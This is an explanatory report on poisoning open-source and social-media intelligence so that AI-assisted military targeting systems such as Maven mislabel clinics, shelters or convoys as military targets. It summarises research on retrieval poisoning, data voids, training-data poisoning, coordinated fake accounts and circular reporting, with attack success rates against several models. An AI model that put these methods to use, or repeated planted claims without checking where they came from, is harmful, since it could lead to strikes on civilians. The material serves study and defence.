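# Poisoning open-source and social-media intelligence to make civilian sites look like military targets

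## How public information reaches AI-assisted targeting

Analysts draw open-source intelligence from material anyone can read or buy, such as posts, news reports, maps, photographs and commercial satellite images. Social-media intelligence is the part that comes from posts, videos and accounts on social platforms. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), in *Use of Open Source Information by the FBI*, divides open-source material into publicly available information, which the public can get freely, and commercially available information, which companies sell. Armed forces use both alongside secret sources, and increasingly pass what they collect through AI systems that help people decide what to attack.

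Poisoning means planting false material in a source so that the people or machines relying on it reach a false conclusion, in this case that a hospital, a shelter or an aid convoy is a military target. Anyone who can publish can plant such material. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, for tampering with a model's training data. The wider sense suits intelligence work better, because a false page can mislead a system even if it was written long after the system's training ended.

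Public information may pass through a decision-support system before it reaches the people who give orders. This software gathers and ranks information for a human who makes the decision. Older systems follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that the word "support" can mislead, because in many cases these systems seem to weaken the human's role in the decision.

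An AI intelligence agent is a language model that searches, reads and combines sources over several steps and then writes an assessment. It depends on retrieval, in which the system fetches documents and gives them to the model. The agent's early findings shape what it looks for next, so a falsehood found early can misdirect the rest of the search.

### What makes a place a target

Under the law of armed conflict, a place is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action, through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Every other object is a civilian object, and attackers may not target it. Hospitals have extra protection. They lose it only if someone uses them, outside their medical role, for acts that harm the enemy, and then normally only after a warning has been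 ignored.

How a building is used matters most to anyone hoping to deceive analysts, because overhead images often can't show it. They show a building's shape and the vehicles outside, but are much worse at showing who sleeps in the basement or whether a building that was a barracks ten years ago is now a school. Analysts have to get such facts elsewhere, often from what people say and write. They can also get them wrong without being deceived, as US Central Command apparently did by using outdated maps before the February 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

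### From source to strike

Nadibaidze and colleagues list the stages of the targeting cycle as designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving targets, and note that militaries could use decision-support software at every stage. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting, covers most of these stages in a single program.

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and first used to sort drone footage. Google worked on the project but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The system had about 50,000 users in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). NATO allies also use it.

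US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the number has since grown significantly. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents as examples of material relevant to a targeting decision.

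The next step is fusion, in which Maven puts the feeds on one map. Before Maven, analysts carried findings between systems by hand, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said they spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. This is a real improvement, but it also means that errors from very different sources now appear on the same screen. CSIS describes how easily a user can move from one sensor to another, but does not explain how a user would trace a written claim back to whoever first made it.

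Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, then label sites and vehicles. They find possible targets in satellite images or drone video and put a yellow box around them, and human analysts review and validate the labels. Blue marks no-strike zones, according to the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*.

A labelled object can become a proposed target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can have the system generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Staff should then vet each proposed target by checking whether the intelligence behind it is accurate and current. They also compare it with the military's no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, that its forces may not attack without special review.

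If a commander approves, the user can compare available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same interface. The system then takes in damage reports and produces new lists within minutes.

This process is fast. US forces hit 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). This is the vendor's own claim, but if it is right, one planner spends about 14 seconds on each strike. Vetting may take much longer, but false information that enters at the start will be caught only if someone has time to question it.

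### What the language models do

Maven began with computer vision and later added language models through a Palantir layer that connects them to the platform's data. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, describes three of the tools. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to the organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who do not write code build functions that run on a language model.

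Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. They can also look for patterns over time in thousands of computer vision detections. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an agent used detections from drone sensors to recommend next steps. An unnamed NGA official said language models had increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but no method has been published for either figure.

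Sankar denies that AI picks the targets. "That's not what's happening," he said, describing targeting as a process. This is compatible with Klare's account, in which the software generates and ranks lists and people approve what is on them. Human approval offers limited protection against poisoning, however, because the people deciding may be relying on a false summary.

### What feeds Maven, and which models run in it

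The clearest official statement about public sources dates back to the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2021, the *RDTE Vol3 OSD RDTE PB21 Justification Book*. In it, the Pentagon wrote that Project Maven was also bringing AI to the "exploitation" of publicly available information. This includes news reports and public social media. The passage names no platform or feed, and it covers the whole programme, not just the Maven Smart System, which is one of its products.

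Later descriptions focus on sensors. The U.S. Army mentions imagery and full-motion video in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. For the Iran war, Klare lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications "and other sources", which could mean almost anything. CSIS gives a total of 179 sources but doesn't list them.

*Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) says that military planners have come to depend on social media and online news to understand civilian populations, follow adversaries' narratives and gauge public feeling, and that the military's AI platforms run on data scraped from the same sources. It also reports growing concern about data poisoning in the targeting process itself. The article is an opinion piece by the founder of an advisory firm. It identifies no specific feed, and it says the vast majority of the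 data in these systems is about enemy forces. It is fair to conclude that public material reaches the Maven programme, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it reaches the targeting screen or whether it alone has ever determined how a site was labelled.

Maven operates on classified networks, which the military keeps separate from the open internet, so a web page gets in only after a person or an automated feed has copied it across. One obvious route is a tool for uploading documents. An analyst who uploads a digest of local news would bring in any falsehoods it contains, and the model would have no access to the accounts or websites they came from.

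The models used in Maven changed during 2026. Anthropic's Claude powered the system's language functions after Palantir brought it to classified networks under a November 2024 partnership. Anthropic then refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". In early October, the BBC found that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether, in a story Prensa Libre ran in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

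The replacements are models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and models with publicly available weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar said the people who build applications choose among them. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Which model handles which task is not public, and the choice can differ between applications. A test of how easily a planted page misleads one model is therefore weak evidence about Maven as a whole.

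In March 2026, Michael credited xAI with "some real-time content advantages". The public version of xAI's Grok can search posts on the social network X, but it is unclear from his remark whether the military version can too.

### Agents, and other armies

Language-model agents are spreading unevenly through the Pentagon beyond Maven. The department runs a separate platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, and in July 2026 its task force trained sailors of the US Pacific Fleet in Hawaii to build AI agents. But in September one official told Vincent that the platform offered no programming access and said, "I can't build agents" there. The same official did four hours' worth of government work in 20 minutes at home, using a private subscription to Claude.

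The evidence for a bigger step is weaker, because it is a secondhand report of a plan. 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* quotes a forecast by Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence that no human had handled. If the agency carried out the plan, a whole class of reports now reaches commanders before any analyst has checked where the claims came from.

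Nadibaidze and colleagues treat AI decision support as a global trend and examine the wars in Ukraine and Gaza alongside Project Maven. In Ukraine, the public has an unusually open channel to targeting staff. Citizens can report sightings of Russian forces through a government chatbot, eVorog, after confirming their identity through a state app. In Gaza, journalists have reported that Israel used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings for attack and another, Lavender, to mark people as suspected militants. Those reports mainly concern surveillance data, so they are evidence of AI-assisted targeting but only weak evidence that it relies on public posts.

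Krohley describes China as a producer of false material. He writes that Chinese state-sponsored actors already use AI agents to run influence operations that once needed teams of people. He does not address how far the Chinese military relies on public material for its own targeting.

### How a falsehood gets in

The simplest route is text, such as a news item, a post or an entry on a public map claiming that fighters have moved into a clinic. On a well-covered question, this claim would compete with many better sources. But wars produce many questions with little reliable coverage, which researchers call data voids, and a single page may be most of what an agent finds on one of them.

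A second route uses coordinated inauthentic accounts, which are profiles run by one actor that pose as unconnected people. The actor repeats the claim through them until several witnesses seem to have reported it. Krohley says that one AI system can now manage thousands of such accounts, each with its own history and habits, but he gives no measurements.

Images are the third, and someone can doctor a photograph, generate one, or put a new caption on an old one. Krohley's most worrying example is synthetic satellite imagery of deployments that never took place. But posting something online cannot alter the US military's own drone video, so a fake picture would more probably enter with the open-source material and support a written claim.

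Poisoning public information requires no hacking, unlike prompt injection, a better-known attack on language models. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. The hidden text might, for example, tell the model to leave out some of its findings. The attack works because the model treats text it should analyse as instructions to follow. Engineers can address this problem by filtering documents or limiting what a document can make the model do.

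A poisoned page may contain only a false statement in ordinary words, with no hidden instructions. An agent that ignores every hidden command could still retrieve the page, summarise it accurately and report that there are soldiers in a clinic.

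## How a false post enters an AI agent's report

Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent who is using a clinic near the front line, and someone has posted online that fighters moved in last week. The post must pass several steps to appear in the agent's report, and it can fail at any of them.

### From question to report

Basic retrieval happens once, before the model writes its answer. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) notes that the most recent language models have this mechanism built in.

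An agent repeats the process many times. It splits the question into smaller ones, such as who runs the clinic, when it opened and what has happened nearby, and writes search queries for each. The search engine returns links with snippets of about 25 words. The agent opens some of the pages, or uses the snippet if a site blocks it. It picks out passages that seem relevant, cuts them to fit a word limit, and often searches again using what it has just found. Then it writes a report with citations.

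Planted text can enter as a new page or as an addition to a page the agent would have found anyway, such as a discussion thread or a wiki entry. It can be lost at many more points before it reaches the report. A moderator may delete it, or the search engine may rank the page too low for the agent to see. If the search does return the page, the planted sentence may fall outside the word limit or look irrelevant. The agent may also cite the page for something else and leave out the false claim.

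Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, reduce all this to two quantities:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

Exposure means that the search returns the altered text to the agent. A mention means that the planted name appears in the final report. In one test, an agent answered 460 questions about supplements. Its searches returned the planted text for 99 of them, an exposure rate of 21.5 percent. Of those 99 reports, 46 named a compound that doesn't exist, a mention rate, given exposure, of 46.5 percent. Overall, 10 percent of the reports named such a compound.

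As a made-up example, suppose an agent repeats a planted claim half the time it sees one. For a large city hospital with hundreds of articles about it, the agent's searches might return the false page in 4 runs out of 100, leading to 2 false reports. For a clinic that opened last month and has much less written about it, they might return the false page in 80 runs out of 100, leading to 40 false reports.

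The formula is this short only because the researchers planted invented names, which an agent could hardly find anywhere else. Another source could give an agent the claim that fighters are using a clinic, or the agent could make it up. For a false claim like that, the formula would also have to count reports that make the claim even though the agent never saw the planted page.

### Thirteen words on one page

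In the main experiment, at Cornell Tech, Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions through three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions were grouped into 11 clusters, each with many wordings of one kind of request, such as finding brunch or cancelling a cable contract. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to write their reports.

User-written pages, mostly Reddit threads, made up 17 to 23 percent of the web addresses the agents retrieved. For every agent, at least 10 of the 11 question clusters had a user-written page that turned up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube page for all 11 questions in a cluster comparing products. Running dozens of searches can make an agent look thorough even if they all lead to the same thread.

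To avoid misleading real people, the team used software to intercept and alter the search results instead of posting anything. The software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the snippet of one page per cluster. Searches returned that page in 57 to 76 percent of runs, and in those runs the invented name appeared in 38 to 51 percent of the reports.

The paper's abstract gives that last range as the share of reports that cited the planted text, which makes the attack sound more reliable than it was. The detailed results show that the range excludes every run in which the search never returned the page. Across all runs, the invented name appeared in 22 percent of OmniThink's reports, 31 percent of Co-STORM's and 37 percent of STORM's. These rates are still high for 13 words of planted text. However, the researchers had an advantage over a real attacker because they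 chose the pages from the agents' own search logs.

When the agents read whole Reddit threads, the planted text made up at most 4 percent of what they retrieved, but 30 to 53 percent of the exposed runs still mentioned the invented name. Co-STORM put every snippet it received into its notes, while OmniThink screened out some of the planted text by keeping only the three passages closest in meaning to each section of its report.

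The results also varied with the subject of the false post. A fake roadside assistance service got into 45 to 100 percent of exposed reports, depending on the agent, while a fake cryptocurrency got into 0 to 30 percent. The researchers suspect that the roadside service did not stand out, whereas an unknown cryptocurrency prompted more caution from the model. Fighters do sometimes move into clinics, so if the researchers are right, a false claim that they have done so probably would not stand out either.

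Zhang and colleagues could not attack the commercial research agents without posting falsehoods on the live web, so they counted how often the agents cited user-written pages. About 12 percent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research went to such pages, while OpenAI's equivalent cited only three in 176 reports. A developer's choice of sources can therefore make a large difference to an agent's exposure to false posts. After an early draft of the paper circulated, moderators of a Reddit forum on supplements recognised that people were already trying this kind of attack on their forum.

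### Questions with almost no answers online

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) at New York University Abu Dhabi constructed 56 data voids and put one page online for each, using falsehoods they had chosen to be harmless. One page falsely claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all painted red, and explained why.

The researchers then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. In 31 percent of the 504 responses, the chatbot cited the planted page, used its content or listed it as a source. The 15 least visible pages never appeared, and excluding them raises the rate to 42 percent. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound because several pages that seemed to agree might have had more influence.

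Only 26.8 percent of the 149 responses that cited or used planted content included a warning, such as a note that the claim was unverified. Asking in a sceptical tone made warnings more common but did not reliably keep planted content out of the answer.

Falsehoods attached to a recent event worked best, with odds of success about three and a half times the average. Questions that presupposed a conspiracy worked worst, perhaps because they set off the models' safeguards. The team could not predict very well which falsehoods would succeed. Differences between individual voids accounted for more than a third of the variation that remained after the team allowed for every factor it had varied.

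A small clinic in a war zone has a lot in common with these invented topics. It may have opened recently, its name may have several spellings, and reporters may be unable to reach it. Staff who fear an attack have little reason to say online who is inside. A shelter that opened in a school last night has no history as a shelter, and anything written about it counts as breaking news. No published experiment has used such a site, so the comparison is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

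Some data voids exist even in places that reporters cover well, because journalists seldom report that something has not happened. A newspaper is unlikely to run a story saying that a clinic has no fighters in it, so a search may return only the false claim that it does.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit, describes a wartime example in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Russian state-aligned sites claimed that Russian forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI they had not, so mainstream outlets had nothing to cover. The researchers asked Mistral Large about the claim eight times. Some of its answers stated the capture as fact, others attributed it to the Russian defence ministry, and others found no evidence for it. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.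 An analyst could use Claude's answer, but one who asked Mistral only once would not know that its answers varied.

In one respect, deception would be easier in targeting than in the Abu Dhabi chatbot experiment. Guerra and colleagues assumed that someone had already prompted the user to ask about the invented topic, which a real deceiver would have to arrange. An analyst reviewing a clinic will search for it by name anyway.

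### Poisoning the model instead

In all these cases, the false text reaches the model after its training has ended. An attacker could instead try to get the text into the training data, so that the model can repeat the falsehood without retrieving it from a web page. This is slower and much less likely to work.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text from public comment sections would survive into a training set. They simulated the process on pages from Common Crawl, a huge public web archive that supplies most of the text in several open training sets. They found comments on 3.4 percent of pages. When they replaced those comments with planted ones, 71.9 percent survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these three percentages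 gives about 0.13 percent of documents.

That is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of one large training set. Earlier research found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, whatever its size. At a success rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 through.

Text that gets into the training set may not change the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models came to prefer the favoured company. The researchers then applied instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while larger ones kept less than 15 percent. Even the larger ones were tiny by current standards, so it is hard to say what would happen in a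 model that an army might use.

Retrieval is the more practical route for a falsehood about one particular building, since a model can't have learned in training about a clinic that opened after its data was collected. Training seems better suited to spreading a general impression, such as that hospitals in a certain city often double as bases. That impression would be part of the model, so it would be present even on a classified network that blocks web pages. It would also be harder to remove, since developers can block a bad page in minutes but may have to retrain a model from scratch.

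### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network, the most studied real campaign, may have been aimed at both routes. It is a group of pro-Russian websites that VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed in February 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) put it at 150 sites, which mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filtered the sites out of its training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found its material both on Wikipedia, which many developers use for training, and in chatbots' answers.

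Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network's millions of republished articles were probably aimed at AI, since few people would read them. This tactic became known as "LLM grooming". In March 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard found that leading chatbots had repeated the network's narratives in 33 percent of their responses (Meduza, 2025), which seemed to confirm that the tactic worked.

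Amyn Jan, a former chief AI architect at the US Department of War, and the writer Mitzi Perdue argue that a large volume of false posts can mislead AI systems, because the systems treat claims that appear often as credible. In an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, they imagine officials watching an AI system wrongly confirm that an enemy has broken a ceasefire. Their evidence is an online forum where only AI agents post and where, they write, claims came to be accepted as true through repetition. They give no measurements, so the essay is better read as a warning than as a finding.

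Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, think the volume of material the Pravda network publishes matters much less than gaps in mainstream coverage. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they repeatedly put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 responses. Only 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent referred to a Pravda site. All 34 references came in answers to narrow questions about details that the mainstream press had not covered. If the network had influenced the models' answers in general, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

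A sample of 13 questions is small, but a much larger study also found low rates. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 responses. Even when a question was about a narrative the Kremlin was pushing, the answers agreed with that narrative less than 10 percent of the time.

Other results are considerably worse. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, says about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims and only 52 percent directly rebutted them. Euronews (2026) described a case in which Mistral Small 3.2 backed a false story about the Ukrainian president mining cryptocurrency and cited the foundation's supposed investigation as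 evidence. GDI, which asked only about known data voids, found that Claude and Mistral repeated contested claims in about 70 percent of answers.

Much of the gap between under 10 percent and 70 percent probably comes from the choice of questions, but the studies also count different things. GDI's figure includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of the answers where it repeated one, compared with 20 percent for Mistral.

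*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, analysed 18,263 responses about the 2026 Latvian election. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids cannot explain all of these citations. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of them, and open Russian state media and institutions for most of the rest. Language made the biggest difference. Answers in Russian cited such sources 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4 percent in Latvian. The answers were generally factual, so citing such a source did not usually mean that an answer was false. Still, an agent that searches in the language of a war zone may find very different sources from one that searches in English.

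Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes how a story that has spread through enough fringe outlets can fill a void and end up in AI summaries. On balance, the evidence suggests that millions of articles have not skewed chatbots' answers in general, but there is fairly strong evidence that chatbots can repeat a planted story when there is little else to find.

Alyukov and colleagues find this reassuring because ordinary users seldom ask highly specific questions about poorly covered topics, but targeting staff ask such questions as part of their job.

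### How far the results carry over to military systems

None of these experiments used military software or tested whether a system would identify a building as a target. The systems tested searched the open web, whereas the Maven Smart System runs on classified networks and its operators can choose which feeds to copy in.

Curated feeds should reduce exposure, since a stranger can't simply add a page to them, but they still carry any false claims their sources post. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1.96 million tweets about the war in Ukraine from 48 professional open-source intelligence communities. The study put the rate of misinformation at 9 percent. An analyst might well choose to follow accounts like these. Once a false claim is in such a feed, an agent may be as likely to repeat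 it as it would be on the open web, or more likely if the feed contains fewer documents that contradict it.

Copying pages onto a closed network takes time, which gives moderators a chance to delete a false post first. But if a post is copied on Monday and the website removes it on Tuesday, the copy will stay on the classified network until somebody deletes it. Running the model on the military's own hardware would not help with this, because a local model can repeat a false page as easily as one in the cloud. Several studies in the survey recommend local models for sensitive work, but their concern is that queries could leak to outside companies.

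Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if an invented restaurant appeared anywhere in a report, even at the end of a list of real ones. But a report on a clinic might mention an unconfirmed post about fighters and still conclude that the clinic is civilian. The published mention rates therefore probably overstate how often an agent would reach the wrong conclusion about a site. Even a properly hedged sentence, though, could lead someone to look at the clinic as a possible target.

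GPT-4o-mini is also far weaker than the models available in late 2026, and better models may be more careful. GDI's results suggest that a better model helps only partly, since Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested claims about as often as Mistral Large did but expressed doubt about them much more often.

Researchers could settle these questions by feeding deliberate falsehoods to agents built for intelligence work. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies in July 2026 and found that researchers had tested agentic systems for open-source intelligence only when nobody was trying to deceive them. The studies dealt mostly with collecting and analysing information, and much less with verifying it. Only one measured how often such a system made unsupported claims in its final output. The rate was 4 percent, under favourable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce.

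Researchers in the field already knew the danger of planted intelligence. One study in the survey used GPT-2, an early language model, to write fake reports about cyber threats. Ten professional threat hunters judged most of the fakes to be true, and the fakes also corrupted a database that software had built from such reports. The survey covers 74 studies selected by hand, so it may have missed some tests, and armed forces may have run others in secret.

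## How coordinated accounts imitate independent confirmation

An analyst who finds a post about fighters in a clinic normally looks for a second source. Matching reports from four other accounts strengthen the claim only if those accounts might have reported something else, or stayed silent, had there been no fighters.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between witnesses is persuasive because they could have disagreed. A neighbour who saw only ambulances might have said so. If one person runs all five accounts, they will all carry the same story whether it is true or false, so the last four posts add no evidence to the first.

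To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that before looking online, an analyst puts the chance that a hypothetical hospital is in military use at 1 percent. Suppose also that a post claiming military use is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the analyst multiplies the odds of military use by 4 for each independent post.

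A 1 percent chance means odds of 1 to 99. Five independent posts each multiply the odds by 4, which raises them to 1,024 to 99, or about 91 percent. If one author wrote all five posts, the analyst should multiply by 4 only once, which gives odds of 4 to 99, or about 4 percent.

Even 4 percent is too high if the author may be an adversary. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an adversary would post the claim regardless of the truth. Otherwise the account belongs to an honest observer, who posts the claim 40 percent of the time if the hospital is in military use and 10 percent of the time, by mistake, if it is not. Then:

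Pr[post given military use] = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

Pr[post given civilian use] = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.6 (0.58 ÷ 0.37), so one post now raises the chance of military use from 1 percent to only about 1.6 percent.

Extra posts don't help confirm a claim. The table extends the example to several accounts, assuming that any adversary controls all of them and posts from each.

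| Accounts, all posting the claim | No adversary | 1% chance of an adversary | 30% chance of an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 39.3% | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

With a 1 percent chance of an adversary, the probability that the claim is true peaks at two posts and then falls. Each honest observer posts only 40 percent of the time, so even if the claim were true, all five would post only about once in a hundred times. An adversary always produces the full set, so more complete agreement makes it more likely that one person arranged it.

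Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptographic testing. They found that even a low chance of a shared failure makes high confidence very hard to reach.

A planted post is most dangerous where people already suspect the building. An analyst who starts with a 20 percent estimate of military use would reach 50 percent after one post with a likelihood ratio of 4.

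### Circular reporting

Sources can lose their independence without anyone running fake accounts. In circular reporting, a single claim reaches people through several channels, and they count it as several confirmations.

One well-documented case is the claim, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the CIA's operations directorate reported the deal in October 2001. It issued a second report in February 2002, with what it described as the agreement's "verbatim text", and a third followed in March. The first two relied on the same foreign intelligence service, which the press widely identified as Italy's.

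In March 2003 the US government learned that France's initial assessment, which had seemed to offer separate support, was based on the same documents, according to a Senate report passage quoted by Talking Points Memo, a political news site. The documents were forgeries, which the International Atomic Energy Agency recognized as soon as it reviewed them, partly because one gave the wrong weekday for a meeting.

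Some of the evidence may have been independent. CBS News reported that Britain always maintained its intelligence did not come from the forged documents, and other reports alleged that Iraq had sought uranium in Somalia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For the Italian, French and American reports, though, the number of governments that believed the story was a poor measure of the evidence for it. Intelligence services protect their sources even from allies, which makes a common origin hard to spot.

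AI agents can recreate this problem within one office. If three agents read the same feed and reach the same conclusion, their user may think that three independent analysts agree. In an experiment described in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the question was settled by a majority vote or by a judge who could read the original material. The paper also warns that as agents summarise each other's reports, the common source becomes harder to see, and a connection that one agent only inferred can be reported as a verified fact.

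### How models respond to false agreement

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted agreement changes an agent's answer. Its June 2026 experiment, SearchGEO, gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean search results and six times with different kinds of planted material, for a total of 308 cases per model, including 264 attacks. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the product or service that the planted pages promoted.

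The attacks' overall success rate ranged from 0.0 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent against Gemini 3 Flash, and it also depended heavily on the type of planted material. Hidden commands to the agent succeeded 0.3 percent of the time on average, while a single page posing as an authority succeeded 14 percent of the time. Three pages that looked unconnected, such as a review, a forum thread and a news item, succeeded 25 percent of the time on average and about 73 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Flash.

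A chain of citations did even better, averaging 37 percent. A review cited a fake authority, and a forum post cited both. This deliberate circular reporting outperformed the three unconnected pages on nine of the 13 models.

The researchers then varied the number of planted pages, testing only Gemini 3 Flash. False consensus succeeded in 39, 55 and 77 percent of cases with one, two and three distinct sources, respectively. Repeating a single source or moving the planted pages up or down the search results made almost no difference.

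The model gave a claim more weight when different sources supported it, as a careful human would, but it wrongly treated sources that looked different as independent. It gave little extra weight to copies, but it did not discount pages in different styles that served the same purpose.

When the citation chain did not win a recommendation, 15 percent of answers still moved substantially towards what the attacker wanted. In an intelligence report, a shift like this might mean describing a hospital as "possibly" in military use.

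The two models that best resisted the attacks seem to have done so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. GPT-5.4 mini, which the attacks fooled 0.8 percent of the time, usually searched only once and appeared to rely on its training data, which would not cover a new clinic.

A smaller test suggests as much. Models had to recommend add-ons for a new AI agent program, and three planted pages in the search results recommended one that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini recommended the invented add-on in all ten cases. Claude never did, but when the search results contained no planted pages, it wrongly rejected the real program or its add-ons in eight of ten cases. A model this suspicious might also dismiss truthful posts from a hospital's staff.

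SearchGEO is limited as evidence about targeting because it tested recommendations, not judgements about how a building is used. Its software also placed the planted pages in the results of the agent's first search, so the success rate would be lower on the open web, where an agent might not find them. Chen and colleagues tried defences, which reduced the success rate on some models without eliminating it.

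### What account networks can do now

The planted pages in SearchGEO stayed in the laboratory, but governments already run networks of invented people on real platforms. In *From Texas to Tehran*, Murray and Linvill (2026) identified at least 62 accounts affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. One group posted in Spanish, posing as people in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile. Another posted in English, posing as people in Scotland, England and Ireland.

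Fox News' *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts* lists slightly fewer accounts, with 47 on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky. The X accounts wrote 59,403 original posts, according to The Jerusalem Post, an average of about 1,260 each.

Euronews (2026) reported that these accounts spent months gaining followers before the war with Iran began in late February 2026, then switched to posting footage of Iranian strikes. Anyone who checked one on the first day of the war would have found a long posting history and a real audience. An account's age is therefore weak evidence that its owner is genuine. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Clemson University centre that found the network, told PolitiFact that such campaigns create their accounts by hand and work them into particular online communities.

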